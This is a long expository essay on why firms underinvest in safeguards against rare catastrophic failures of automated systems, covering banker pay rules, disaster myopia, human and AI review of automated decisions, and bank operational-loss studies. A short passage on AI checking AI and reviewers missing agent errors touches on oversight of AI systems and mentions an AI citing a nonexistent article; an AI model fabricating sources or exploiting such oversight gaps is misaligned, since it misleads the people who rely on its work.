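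A bank must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest. On a bonus of £1 million, it defers £468,000, compared with £600,000 under the old rules. Payments can start after one year, so if the bank pays in four equal parts, it holds back only £117,000 during the fourth year.

The regulator chose four years partly because its analysis found that banks had discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking within that time, and fewer than half within three years. This is a reasonable basis for a rule about ordinary bad decisions but a poor guide to tail risks, because the analysis can't include outcomes that haven't yet been discovered. The hypothetical system has only a 2% chance of failing within four years.

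Banks may choose longer periods, and they can still take back bonuses they have paid. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) gives the UK's clawback period as seven to ten years. The regulator counts clawback among the remaining protections.

#### America's narrow clawback

US clawback rules cover many more companies but far fewer kinds of failure. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022 requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to recover some executive bonuses after correcting a significant error in their accounts. The company must recover whatever it paid over the previous three years because of the wrong figures, whether or not the executive was to blame.

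The rule would not affect the manager in the running example. The firm did save $10 million a year, so its accounts were accurate and would need no correction after the disaster. A company can write a broader clawback policy, but the rule doesn't require it to recover pay for careless risk-taking.

#### When deferral makes managers more careful

Even when failures arrive quickly, a deferral rule may not reduce risk, because shareholders set managers' pay and, if they want risk, can respond by changing another part of the contract. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) analyses this response in a model of a bank whose shareholders want too little care because they expect a government rescue.

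Delaying a fixed bonus has two opposite effects on the manager's incentive to take care. A bank's survival for five years is better evidence of care than its survival for three, so a later bonus rewards care more accurately. But the manager values a later bonus less, partly because the bank may fail in the meantime through bad luck. Shareholders can offset this with a larger bonus or a higher salary. They can still obtain any level of care, and a deferral rule changes only what each level costs them.

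The rule's effect therefore depends on whether it adds more to the cost of a careless manager or a careful one. Suppose a contract that produces little care pays a $500,000 bonus after three years, while one that produces more care pays $1 million after four. Each extra year of waiting costs the shareholders another 10% of the bonus, because they have to compensate the manager for the delay.

| Minimum deferral | Extra cost of the less careful contract | Extra cost of the more careful contract |
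|---|---|---|
| Four years | $50,000 | 0 |
| Ten years | $350,000 | $600,000 |

The four-year rule encourages care by making carelessness relatively more expensive. The ten-year rule discourages care because the careful manager has the larger bonus, and larger bonuses cost more to delay.

Hoffmann and colleagues find that moderate deferral of bonuses reliably increases care only when managers have good offers elsewhere. Those offers determine how much the pay package must be worth, so shareholders who want more care have to pay later rather than pay more. When managers have poor alternatives, the effect depends on how quickly failures reveal careless work. Very long deferral always reduces care in the model.

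Clawback of bonuses adds little in the model, because shareholders who must defer a bonus anyway will already make it depend on the bank's survival. Shareholders can also shift pay from bonuses to salary, which the rules don't cover. Something like this seems to have happened in Britain. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes a trend towards fixed pay. The regulators hope shorter deferral will help to reverse it. Banks can cut a bonus after a bad decision much more easily than a salary.

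Hoffmann and colleagues argue that bad pay contracts result from shareholders' own appetite for risk. They would first require shareholders to fund more of the bank with their own money, and regulate pay only if that isn't possible. The argument fits the hypothetical firm with $200 million, whose owners don't want the safeguard and would find some other way to reward a manager for leaving it out. It is weaker for the firm with $10 billion, because its owners do want the safeguard and a better contract could align the manager's interests with theirs.

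### Pay that disappears in a bankruptcy

A firm can also pay managers partly in debt-like claims, such as an uninsured company pension. The manager gains nothing extra from the pension if the firm does very well but loses it if the firm goes bankrupt, and so shares some of the lenders' fear of disaster. Alex Edmans and Qi Liu, whom Hoffmann and colleagues cite, propose combining shares with such pensions.

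Such a pension can do more than a clawback, because it may stay at risk for decades. Suppose the manager at the $200 million firm has a $5 million pension fund that stays at risk for 30 years. The safeguard lowers the chance of bankruptcy in that time from about 14% to 1.5%, which is worth about $620,000 to the manager on average. With a $7.2 million fund, this gain would outweigh the lost bonuses. These figures ignore the manager's impatience and assume that later managers neither remove the safeguard nor add one, so in practice the fund would have to be larger.

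The pension gives the manager no reason to avoid the $5 billion disaster at the firm with $10 billion, because that firm could pay for it and survive. The manager would keep the whole pension even though the owners had lost half their company.

Patrick Bolton and colleagues propose tying bank chief executives' pay to the price of insurance against the bank's default. That price moves every day, so a chief executive could lose money as soon as investors noticed a danger, years before any failure. The scheme works only for risks that investors can see, and they are unlikely to know that a bank has left a safeguard out of its lending software.

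### Holding one manager responsible

All these forms of pay respond to a failure or to fear of one. A regulator can instead penalize a manager for leaving out a safeguard, whether or not anything has gone wrong. If being caught would cost the manager $3 million in future earnings, a 30% chance of being caught within the three years would outweigh the lost bonuses. A penalty imposed only after a failure would have to be about $67 million to do the same.

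Britain's Senior Managers Regime takes a step in this direction by making named executives at banks and other financial firms responsible for particular parts of the business. Regulators can fine or ban an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules. Under the 2025 changes, banks must consider how well the responsible executive has dealt with the regulator's concerns when they set that person's bonus. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks to freeze deferred pay while they investigate someone, even past the normal payment date.

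A ban can cost an executive far more than one year's bonus, and the blame for a decision can't pass to a successor. But the regulator has to establish which safeguards a careful manager would have installed, which is hard for a new kind of system. Too harsh a penalty could also make managers refuse useful automation. An executive who earns a bonus of only $200,000 a year if the system works, but risks a ban if it fails, may well prefer to keep the clerks, even though society would gain $1.5 million a year from the protected system.

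## Why firms check automated decisions too little

Even a manager who would be held personally responsible for a failure has to judge how likely one is. The obvious evidence is the system's own record, which provides very little information about a tail risk.

### What ten quiet years prove

Suppose the hypothetical system has run for ten years without a failure. If the yearly chance of failure is p and the years are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰. Statisticians usually put an upper bound on p by finding the value at which so good a record would occur only 5% of the time:

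(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26

At 95% confidence, the yearly chance of failure could be as high as 26%, about 52 times the true chance of 1 in 200. It takes about 600 failure-free years to bring this upper bound down to 1 in 200, and about 6,000 to reach the 1 in 2,000 that the safeguard achieves.

A director also can't tell from the record whether the safeguard works. A system has a 95.1% chance of a clean decade without a working safeguard and a 99.5% chance with one. A director who initially gives the safeguard a 50% chance of working should therefore raise that to only 51% after a clean decade.

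Sixty firms with ten years of experience each would supply 600 firm-years of evidence if their failures were independent. If they all use the same model, they are likely to fail at the same time, so their combined experience adds little to what one firm could learn in ten years. Insurers struggle to pool the risk for the same reason.

Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, explain that if a plain floods once every 25 years and its climate and landscape stay the same, a few centuries of records give a good estimate of the odds. If the causes change between floods, old records are little help in predicting the next one. Software changes much faster than a flood plain. If a vendor updates its model twice a year, each version has only six months of history. Earlier versions give some evidence of how well the vendor tests, but twenty clean updates in a row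 are still consistent with a chance as high as 14% that the next one causes a disaster. Firms also tend to trust a system with bigger decisions after a period without failures, so its record may come from lower-stakes decisions than the ones it now makes.

Guttentag and Herring point out that someone who understands how a coin works knows the chance of heads without ever tossing it. A firm can likewise learn more about the odds of failure by examining and testing its system than by waiting for it to fail. But the firm has to pay for the tests, and they look unnecessary when the system has had no serious failures.

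### How people learn about rare losses

Experiments suggest that people are too reassured by records that show few or no problems. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students a series of gambles. Half read the odds. The others had two buttons that each drew a random payoff, and they could click them as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

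One of the problems resembles the decision about the safeguard. Participants could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, a slightly larger loss on average. Only 36% of those who had read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by clicking. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and in each problem the rare outcome seemed to matter less to those who had learned by clicking.

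Small samples explain much of the gap. The typical participant drew 15 times per problem, and in 78% of cases the rare outcome came up less often than its odds implied. In the problem above, all 12 people who saw fewer large losses than the odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also mattered more than earlier ones. The second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

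Researchers disagree about whether people underweight rare events only because unlucky samples contain too few of them. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe an objection by Craig Fox and Liat Hadar that unlucky sampling could explain the whole effect, but argue that the bias goes further. If the objection is right, a firm can correct the bias by showing its managers the odds, though this may not be enough if people also neglect rare events they have seen. Either way, small samples alone are enough to mislead most firms about a 1-in-200 failure.

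The experiment differs considerably from the decisions firms make. The largest possible loss was 64 cents, and Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a chance of 20% or less as rare. A firm that risks billions can also hire people to estimate the odds.

Banks do hire such people, but Guttentag and Herring argue that they still suffer from "disaster myopia", a tendency to underestimate the chance of a rare shock, partly because they round very small probabilities down to zero. People also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so a shock seems less likely as memories of the last one fade.

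In foreign lending, periods of low losses have been followed by debt crises. Of about 800 foreign bonds sold in the United States in the 1920s, only two had missed any payments by 1930. By 1937, 84% were in some degree of default. In the 1970s, Citibank lost 0.29% of its foreign loans, compared with 0.70% of its domestic loans. When a debt crisis broke out in 1982, nine large American banks had claims on borrowers in Brazil and Mexico equal to 94% of the banks' capital.

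Guttentag and Herring admit that none of this proves the bankers misjudged the odds. Nobody knew the true probability of a crisis, so the loans could have been reasonable bets that failed. They suggest looking for symptoms of misjudgment instead. A firm that has gathered no information about how much it could lose has probably not considered how likely a loss is. Short bonus horizons make managers less likely to gather that information.

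Guttentag and Herring also describe how banks made short-term loans in the belief that they could get their money out before trouble arrived, even though a country in difficulty can't repay all its lenders at once. Software users may take similar false comfort in being able to switch a system off. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had crashed millions of computers.

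### When managers overreact

Managers also sometimes overestimate risk. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, studied American firms that were near a hurricane's path but escaped damage. These firms increased their cash holdings by 1.1% of total assets, or about $15 million on average, compared with more distant firms. One hurricane doesn't make another more likely, so their risk had not changed.

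The extra cash that neighbouring firms held was about as much as a hurricane would have cost them. Firms that were hit lost an average of $14 million in market value, but a neighbour had only a 6% chance of being hit. A cautious firm might reasonably hold enough cash for the full loss, so the amount alone doesn't prove a mistake. The timing is better evidence, because cash rose for a year and returned to its old level within about another year, while the risk stayed the same. Firms exposed to earthquakes also built up cash after violent earthquakes in other countries, which local economic disruption can't explain.

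Professional investors behave similarly. *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* (Alok, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that fund managers near a disaster avoided shares in the affected area much more than distant managers did, and that the difference faded with time. *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?* (Fich and Xu, 2025) examined 357,649 votes and found that funds in areas hit by a hurricane became more likely to support environmental proposals at companies the hurricane had not affected.

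These results are compatible with disaster myopia if managers judge a risk by how vividly they remember it. Such managers would take too few precautions in most years and too many just after a scare. A firm that hears of an alarming software failure every 20 years, and then pays for a safeguard for two years, is protected only 10% of the time. More frequent alarms may not help much. Dessaint and Matray found that firms raised their cash holdings after the first and second nearby hurricanes but not after later ones.

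### Why reviewers stop looking

A firm could avoid relying on memory by having someone check each decision, but this work becomes less rewarding as the system improves. Suppose each check takes five minutes. If 1 decision in 100 is wrong, a reviewer finds an error about once a day. If the system improves until only 1 in 10,000 is wrong, the reviewer finds one about every five months. Reviewers find it hard to stay alert for errors this rare, even though the remaining errors may be the most expensive.

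The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation turns workers into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested this kind of supervision on 36 people who completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had an error that made automatic tests fail, and sometimes had an error that the tests missed. Participants readily noticed the errors that made tests fail, but they often missed the others while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

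In interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said they had checked the system's work at first but stopped once it was doing a good job. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Similarly, paid testers of Claude Code refused a dangerous command less often after fifty prompts.

The programming study is small and can't show how often a bank's staff would miss a bad loan. But its participants wore sensors that tracked their eyes and heart rate, which probably made them more attentive than an unobserved employee at the end of a long day.

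*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research finding that people rely less on bad advice if they must make their own decision before seeing the computer's. Explanations from the AI help when checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task, but otherwise they can make people trust it too much. Having people decide first also uses up much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

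Firms rely heavily on human review, even though it is imperfect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also compares two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A firm that compares products by accuracy alone would miss this difference in review costs.

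The amount of work to check is growing too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI could produce more than reviewers can handle long before its output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. It quotes Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

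### When a check costs more than the firm will pay

Catalini and colleagues build their economic model around this bottleneck. For each task, they compare the cost of automating it with the cost of verification, which means checking whether the result is right. More computing power makes automation cheaper. The cost of verification is

w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time before the true outcome becomes known, and S is the expert's experience. A firm automates a task when a machine costs less than a worker. It checks the result only if verification costs less than B, its verification budget, which is the most it will pay for a check. This divides tasks into four groups.

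| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Machines do the work and people check it | Machines do the work and nobody checks it |
| **Expensive to automate** | People do the work and others can check it | People do the work and others can't readily check it |

The group at the top right is the dangerous one, and the size of the verification budget determines which tasks belong to it. Suppose the hypothetical firm makes a million decisions a year, and the safeguard is an expert who checks each one for $6. Each check prevents $22.50 of expected harm, so it is worth the cost to society. The firm with $200 million bears only 4% of that harm, so its budget is 90 cents per check, which is too little to pay the expert. If it bore all the harm, it could justify checking the same task.

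Experience makes people faster at checking decisions but can also raise their wages, so a check by an expert may cost less or more. An expert who works twice as fast cuts the cost of a $6 check to $3 at the same wage, but at triple the wage the check costs $9. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect experts to work mainly where failures are expensive for the firm, as in health care and finance.

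#### What the model proves

Catalini and colleagues prove four propositions. First, as computing power grows, the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply approaches 100%, while the share that people can afford to check remains limited by their experience. Second, automating routine work reduces that experience unless firms use training to replace the practice that junior staff lose. Third, AI systems' alignment with human intentions settles at a level that rises with the time people spend on oversight and falls as automation gets further ahead of checking. Fourth, a larger verification budget, more training or faster feedback never reduces the share of work that people can check.

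These proofs are simple and follow from the equations that Catalini and colleagues chose. They show what would happen if the equations were right, but don't test the equations against data.

The claim that matters most for underpricing is only a sketch, and Catalini and colleagues leave its full treatment to a later version. Let v be a firm's effort on checking, κ(v) its cost, and ϑ the share of the harm that the firm bears. Firms increase their effort until

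κ′(v) = ϑ × (the harm that a little more checking prevents)

Competing firms do the amount of checking that is best for society when they bear all the harm from their automated decisions (ϑ = 1), and too little when they bear only part of it (ϑ < 1). Suppose the cost of an extra unit of checking is proportional to the amount a firm already does, and each unit prevents the same amount of harm. Then a firm that bears 4% of the harm does 4% of the ideal amount of checking.

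The sketch assumes a very large number of tiny firms whose checking produces tools and knowledge that everyone can use. Even if a firm that small paid for all the harm it caused, it would gain almost nothing from its own contribution to these shared resources. Full liability might therefore lead firms to check their own decisions properly but still invest too little in better ways of checking.

#### Whether checking needs an expert

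The model's pessimistic conclusion depends on verification continuing to require scarce human time. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait for an outcome as a cost, because the expert may have to answer for the decision until then. But a bank can discover that its software misread an applicant's income before the mortgage defaults. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce.

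Protecting against tail risks may take even less expertise. A firm can limit how many orders a trading program places in a minute, or how much a lending system approves in a day, without judging any single decision. The limit wouldn't prevent every bad trade or loan, but it could turn a $5 billion failure into a much smaller one. Limits work less well when the harm can't be measured with a simple count, as when a system gives patients plausible but dangerous advice.

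### Using AI to check AI

Firms can also replace the expert with another AI system. Catalini and colleagues model this option, with AI checks becoming cheaper as computing power grows. They warn of false confidence, because a checker that shares the first system's blind spots will approve its mistakes. In their model, shared errors make AI systems drift from people's intentions much faster, but they assume the size of this effect rather than measure it.

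Even a weak second checker can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. In an example from *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60% together miss only 8% if their mistakes are independent. Two AI systems are likely to share more mistakes than a person and an AI, since language models often choose the same wrong answers even when different companies built them.

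Suppose an AI checker for the hypothetical system costs $300,000 a year. It can't detect half of the possible faults, because it shares the system's weaknesses, and it catches 90% of the rest. It would then miss 55% of failures, so the yearly chance of disaster would fall from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 364.

This flawed checker cuts expected losses by $450,000 a year for the firm with $200 million, so the firm buys it, although it would not buy the $6 million safeguard. Society's expected loss falls by $11.25 million a year.

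A firm that would otherwise have bought the safeguard might test the checker only on the kinds of fault that the checker can detect. It would then record a success rate of 90% and conclude that the checker offers the same protection for $5.7 million less. If the firm switched to the checker, its expected harm would rise from $2.5 million a year to $13.75 million. Catalini and colleagues' warning therefore applies best to firms that already check their systems well.

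A checker may also leave out problems because its instructions are too narrow. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), models given a narrow task leave out safety hazards that they could otherwise report. For example, an AI told to check the arithmetic on a bank's loan applications might not mention that the same person has applied 400 times.

### Whether competition punishes careful firms

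Competition may discourage checking. A firm that skimps on checks can immediately use the savings to undercut its rivals, while a careful firm spends $60 million over ten years on checks that will probably never have a visible benefit.

The argument also requires careless firms to survive for a long time, as most would. If a careful firm has 20 careless rivals, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails in that time, but most of the others will survive and keep prices low. New firms can also enter. Guttentag and Herring report that an average of 66 financial institutions a year joined one international loan market between 1973 and 1980. In a survey of banks, 70% said that aggressive pricing by newcomers was a very important source of pressure on their lending margins. These findings support the claim about prices, but they don't show that careful banks went out of business.

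Buyers must also be unable to recognize careful work, or some would pay extra for it. Catalini and colleagues expect AI services to become what economists call a market for "lemons", in which bad products drive out good ones because buyers can't tell them apart.

Finally, the argument works only if careless firms leave the cost of the disaster out of their prices. They may do so because other people would bear the loss, but in Guttentag and Herring's version, disaster myopia is enough. A rival that would owe the full $5 billion but believes the disaster will never happen will still undercut a firm that knows better. Full liability therefore protects careful firms from competition only if their rivals also estimate the odds reasonably well.

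#### Customers and reputation

A natural objection is that safety is good for business because customers avoid dangerous products. Trout largely accepts this for products that harm their buyers, especially when the failures are small. Customers learn from such failures and buy elsewhere.

A careful firm can also prove its quality by offering a guarantee. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete increasingly by promising to cover losses. In the running example, a promise to pay for all harm costs a careless firm $25 per decision on average. It costs a careful firm $8.50 on average, including the $6 check, so the careful firm can offer the same guarantee at a much lower price. But a firm with $200 million can't credibly promise to cover a $5 billion loss.

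The argument that customers will pay more for safety fails when most of the victims are not customers. Higher prices would cover the cost of the hypothetical firm's safeguard only if its customers bore nearly a quarter of outsiders' losses and knew it. Trout finds that market pressure is weakest for catastrophes that harm outsiders, which are also the risks that people misjudge most.

Even customers harmed by a failure may not leave. Most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed after the outage, partly because switching was difficult. A failure serious enough to frighten the public could also damage the reputation of the whole industry, including firms that had nothing to do with it. Trout compares this danger for AI companies to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A firm that spends $6 million a year to prevent such a disaster also protects its competitors, which pay none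 of the cost.

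## What operational losses at banks show

Most firms never have to disclose what their failed systems and processes cost them, so outsiders can seldom test explanations of how firms treat such losses. Large banks are an exception. The US Federal Reserve requires banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets to report the size, date and type of each operational loss above a set amount. The reports must go back to when the group began recording such losses systematically, and Federal Reserve staff regularly examine them. Banks must also hold capital against operational risk, which gives them more reason than most firms to count their losses carefully.

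Researchers used to rely mainly on losses that reached the press or the courts. The commercial database behind Chernobai and colleagues' study of pay and operational losses contained 2,426 events. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) instead used the Federal Reserve's confidential records of 259,408 events from 2010 to 2018 at 36 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banking groups. These groups held about 82% of US banking assets. They dated each loss from when the event began, so a fine for misconduct that began in 2012 counts as a 2012 loss even if the bank paid it years later.

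### Seven kinds of loss and a few huge ones

The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, divides operational losses into seven types.

| Type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Fraud involving the bank's own staff |
| External fraud | Theft, cyberattacks and other fraud by outsiders |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Discrimination against staff, injuries at work |
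| Clients, products and business practices | Mis-selling, faulty products and other breaches of duty to clients, with the fines and settlements that follow |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, vandalism |
| Business disruption and system failures | Outages, hardware and software failures |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed transactions, processing errors, problems with vendors |

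None of these types is specific to automation. If a lending program discriminates against some applicants, the resulting fine is a client loss. A trading program that sends the wrong orders causes an execution loss, and a crash that takes down the bank's website is a system failure.

In McLemore and Mihov's data, client losses came to $128.7 billion, about 70% of the total. Execution losses came to $32.2 billion, and the other five types totaled $22.4 billion.

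The losses were extremely heavy-tailed. In the median quarter a bank lost about $96,000 for every $1 billion of its assets, but the average was $281,000 because a few losses were very large. A bank had about 252 loss events in an average quarter, two or three of them in the largest 1% relative to bank size. McLemore and Mihov's averages imply that this top 1% accounted for about 82% of all losses measured against assets. JPMorgan lost more than $6.2 billion in the "London Whale" trading scandal in 2012.

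### Banks with more AI staff lost more

Banks don't report how much AI they use, so McLemore and Mihov measured it by the share of employees with AI skills. This measure, which the economist Tania Babina and colleagues developed from a database of CVs, counts people whose job titles, job descriptions, patents, publications or awards contain terms closely tied to AI. The average share at the banks was 0.065, apparently in per cent, which would be about one employee in 1,500.

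McLemore and Mihov compared banks in the same quarter, controlling for size, growth, profitability, patenting and other characteristics. A bank whose share of AI staff was one standard deviation higher had operational losses about 24% higher. The difference is $68,416 a quarter for every $1 billion of assets, or $12 million a quarter for a bank of median size. In their summary of the paper, *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?*, they write that a 10% increase in AI investment raises losses by 4%, but the paper's main estimate implies only about 1.5% for an average bank.

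One standard deviation here is roughly one more AI specialist for every 900 employees. Such a small increase could hardly raise a bank's losses by a quarter on its own, so the number of specialists probably reflects how much the bank had automated its work and used its customers' data.

Banks with more AI staff also had more very large losses. Those with one standard deviation more AI staff had about 17% more loss events overall, 22% more in the largest 10%, and 30% more in the largest 1%. About 84% of the extra losses came from the largest 1% of events. But those events made up nearly the same share of all losses, so AI seems to have been associated with more losses of every size, and only slightly more so among the largest.

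### Whether AI caused the losses

AI staff and losses could rise together without AI causing the losses. A bank that has suffered large losses might hire AI specialists to prevent more. Or a bank that favors bold projects might both hire AI specialists and neglect its controls.

McLemore and Mihov tried to rule this out with an instrument, which is a variable that affects a bank's losses only through how much AI the bank adopts. They used the universities where each bank's scientists and engineers had studied. Some universities were already strong in AI research before 2010, when few companies were interested in it. When demand grew a few years later, those universities could supply more AI graduates, and banks that had long hired from them could recruit more easily. These banks had chosen their universities before AI mattered to them, so if they then had larger losses, the likely reason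 is the AI they adopted.

Measured this way, the effect roughly doubles, with losses about 49% higher for each standard-deviation increase in AI staff. The effect remains when McLemore and Mihov control for the universities' strength in other areas of computer science, the local labour market, the region and the bank's losses from 2000 to 2009.

The instrument is less powerful than the number of loss events suggests. It has a single value for each bank, fixed in 2010, so the test compares only 36 banks. Banks that hired from leading research universities may also have had more complicated businesses, and it is hard to control for every such difference with so few banks.

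McLemore and Mihov also tested the timing of the losses by comparing losses in a given quarter with changes in AI staff over several earlier and later years. Only increases made between one and two years earlier clearly predicted higher losses. They conclude that losses rise about a year after a bank invests and then fade as it fixes early problems, such as new models that work badly with old computer systems.

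Future increases in AI staff did not clearly predict current losses, which counts against the idea that losses led banks to hire AI staff. But this result is imprecise. When McLemore and Mihov tested future increases separately, the estimate for the coming year was more than half as large as the estimate for the delayed effect, and chance alone would produce an estimate that large about 11% of the time.

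The fading of early problems benefits a bank that installs one system and leaves it alone, but a bank that adds new systems every year could have early problems every year. The fading is also little evidence about rare faults. The hypothetical system has the same 1-in-200 chance of failing in its tenth year as in its first.

### Fraud, clients and weak controls

McLemore and Mihov find that three types of loss rose with AI staff: external fraud, client losses and system failures. Their estimates imply that client losses made up about 35% of the total increase in losses, external fraud 25% and system failures only 1%. The evidence for system failures is also weak, because chance would produce a link that strong about 9% of the time and seven types of loss were tested. The rest of the increase came mostly from execution losses and internal fraud, but the estimates for these were too uncertain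 to distinguish from zero.

The losses more clearly linked to AI come from outsiders who exploit a bank's systems and from the bank's bad treatment of clients. McLemore and Mihov suggest that AI gives criminals new ways into a bank and that biased lending models lead to lawsuits and fines. People who worry about automation tend to imagine a program that crashes or runs out of control, but the evidence is weakest for system failures and execution losses, the categories where such problems would mostly appear.

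These explanations are plausible, but the records don't show whether AI contributed to any given loss. Wells Fargo paid $3 billion in penalties after its staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. A penalty like that counts as a client loss and would raise the estimate if the bank happened to employ many AI specialists.

At banks with weak risk management, more AI staff was associated with larger losses. McLemore and Mihov measured risk management with an index based on features such as whether a bank has an officer responsible for risk across the whole company, and how well information about risk reaches senior managers. At banks in the lower half of the index, one standard deviation more AI staff was associated with about 16% higher losses. For the upper half, the estimates imply that more AI staff was associated with lower losses.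 But the index covered only 17 of the 36 banks and ended in 2013, so McLemore and Mihov had to assume that each bank's score stayed the same until 2018.

If the result holds, much of the extra loss was avoidable, because some banks used AI without incurring it. Rules on how banks check their models may therefore matter a lot. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) notes that US regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their revised guidance on these checks.

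### What 36 banks can't show

The *Review of Corporate Finance Studies* has accepted McLemore and Mihov's paper, according to Mihov's *Selected Publications*, but peer review doesn't remove the study's main limitations.

The data end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Most AI at banks then classified or predicted things, such as whether a payment was fraudulent, and did not write to customers or carry out long tasks alone. The staffing measure also suits that period better than the present. In 2015, a bank usually needed specialists to build a machine-learning model, but now it can rent a far more capable one and employ hardly any specialists.

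Even the best loss records contain little information about very rare events. The study covers 852 bank-quarters, equivalent to 213 years at one bank. If every bank had run the hypothetical system without the safeguard for the whole period, there would have been a 34% chance that none of them suffered the disaster. The study's "tail events" are large compared with ordinary losses, but they happen two or three times a quarter at an average bank, so a bank that pays attention can learn from them.

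### Other technologies and other risks

Operational losses may rise with other kinds of innovation too, not only with AI. Frame, McLemore and Mihov (2024), in *Financial Innovation and Risk*, used the same kind of records for 29 bank holding companies from 2000 to 2018. They measured innovation by financial patents, most of them for payments and back-office technology. A one-standard-deviation increase in patenting was associated with 45.5% higher operational losses and more tail events. As with AI, the increase came from external fraud and client losses, and weak risk management made it worse.

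Banks that had patented more in 2005 and 2006 also had larger operational losses during the financial crisis. This somewhat supports the view that new products and systems carry hidden risks that emerge under stress. However, the two studies share authors, data and many banks, so they don't independently confirm each other.

*Artificial Intelligence and Risk-Taking in Banking* (Drăgan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Chinese banks using a different measure of risk. It followed 35 listed banks from 2013 to 2024 and measured each bank's stability by its Z-score, roughly the number of standard deviations by which its return on assets would have to fall to wipe out its equity. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a Z-score about 22% lower the following year, mainly because earnings became more volatile.

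The comparison is reasonably careful, since it follows the same banks over time, and measures based on actual AI investment give similar results. But the main measure counts words in annual reports, including words about cloud computing and big data, and the sample has only 227 yearly observations. The instrument relies partly on AI adoption by other banks in the same province, and a local boom or slump could affect both their investment and the bank's own earnings. The study also does not examine operational losses specifically.

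*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) makes the bolder claim that generative AI sharply reduced US banks' profits and is linking banks in a way that could spread failures. This claim deserves little weight. The paper counts a bank as an adopter if a financial filing contains any of a list of terms, some as general as "digital transformation". The estimate of the effect on profits uses only 126 of the original 809 banks, including 41 adopters. Another analysis reports 24,270 observations, although the paper has profit figures for only 13,777, and some results labelled significant are too uncertain to justify the label. The evidence that banks are becoming linked is that their profits rise when others of similar size adopt AI, which doesn't show that they would fail together.

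Other studies find that AI makes firms safer. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile*, found that firms that invested more in AI had steadier results. McLemore and Mihov cite other research finding that AI helped firms recover from natural disasters and was associated with fewer bad loans at commercial banks. They warn against extending their own finding to other kinds of risk.

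A bank's earnings can become steadier even as its rare losses grow larger. For example, a good forecasting model can reduce everyday loan losses while creating a small chance of a mistake that affects every loan.

Banks' operational losses have recently been low. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026), from an association through which financial firms share loss data, covers 79 banks and finds that total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years. An earlier ORX release, *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty*, reported a total of €13.8 billion, compared with a previous five-year average of €23.8 billion, and suggested that digitalization might have helped by reducing conduct and transaction problems. If AI was adding to losses, other changes reduced them by more.

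But ORX found that the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled in the latest data. That could be a trend or the result of a few bad outages.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Averages across banks can't show why a particular firm failed to take care. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight Capital gives an unusually detailed account of one such failure. Knight traded shares for other brokers' customers, and on 1 August 2012 it joined a new programme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange.

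To take part, Knight had to update the software that sent its orders to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had turned on a trading function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never removed. A technician installed the new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, where the switch still turned on the old function.

The old function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill a customer's order. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop and had not tested the function again. So the eighth server kept sending orders. It made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

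Several simple checks could have prevented or reduced the loss. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. During the crisis, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

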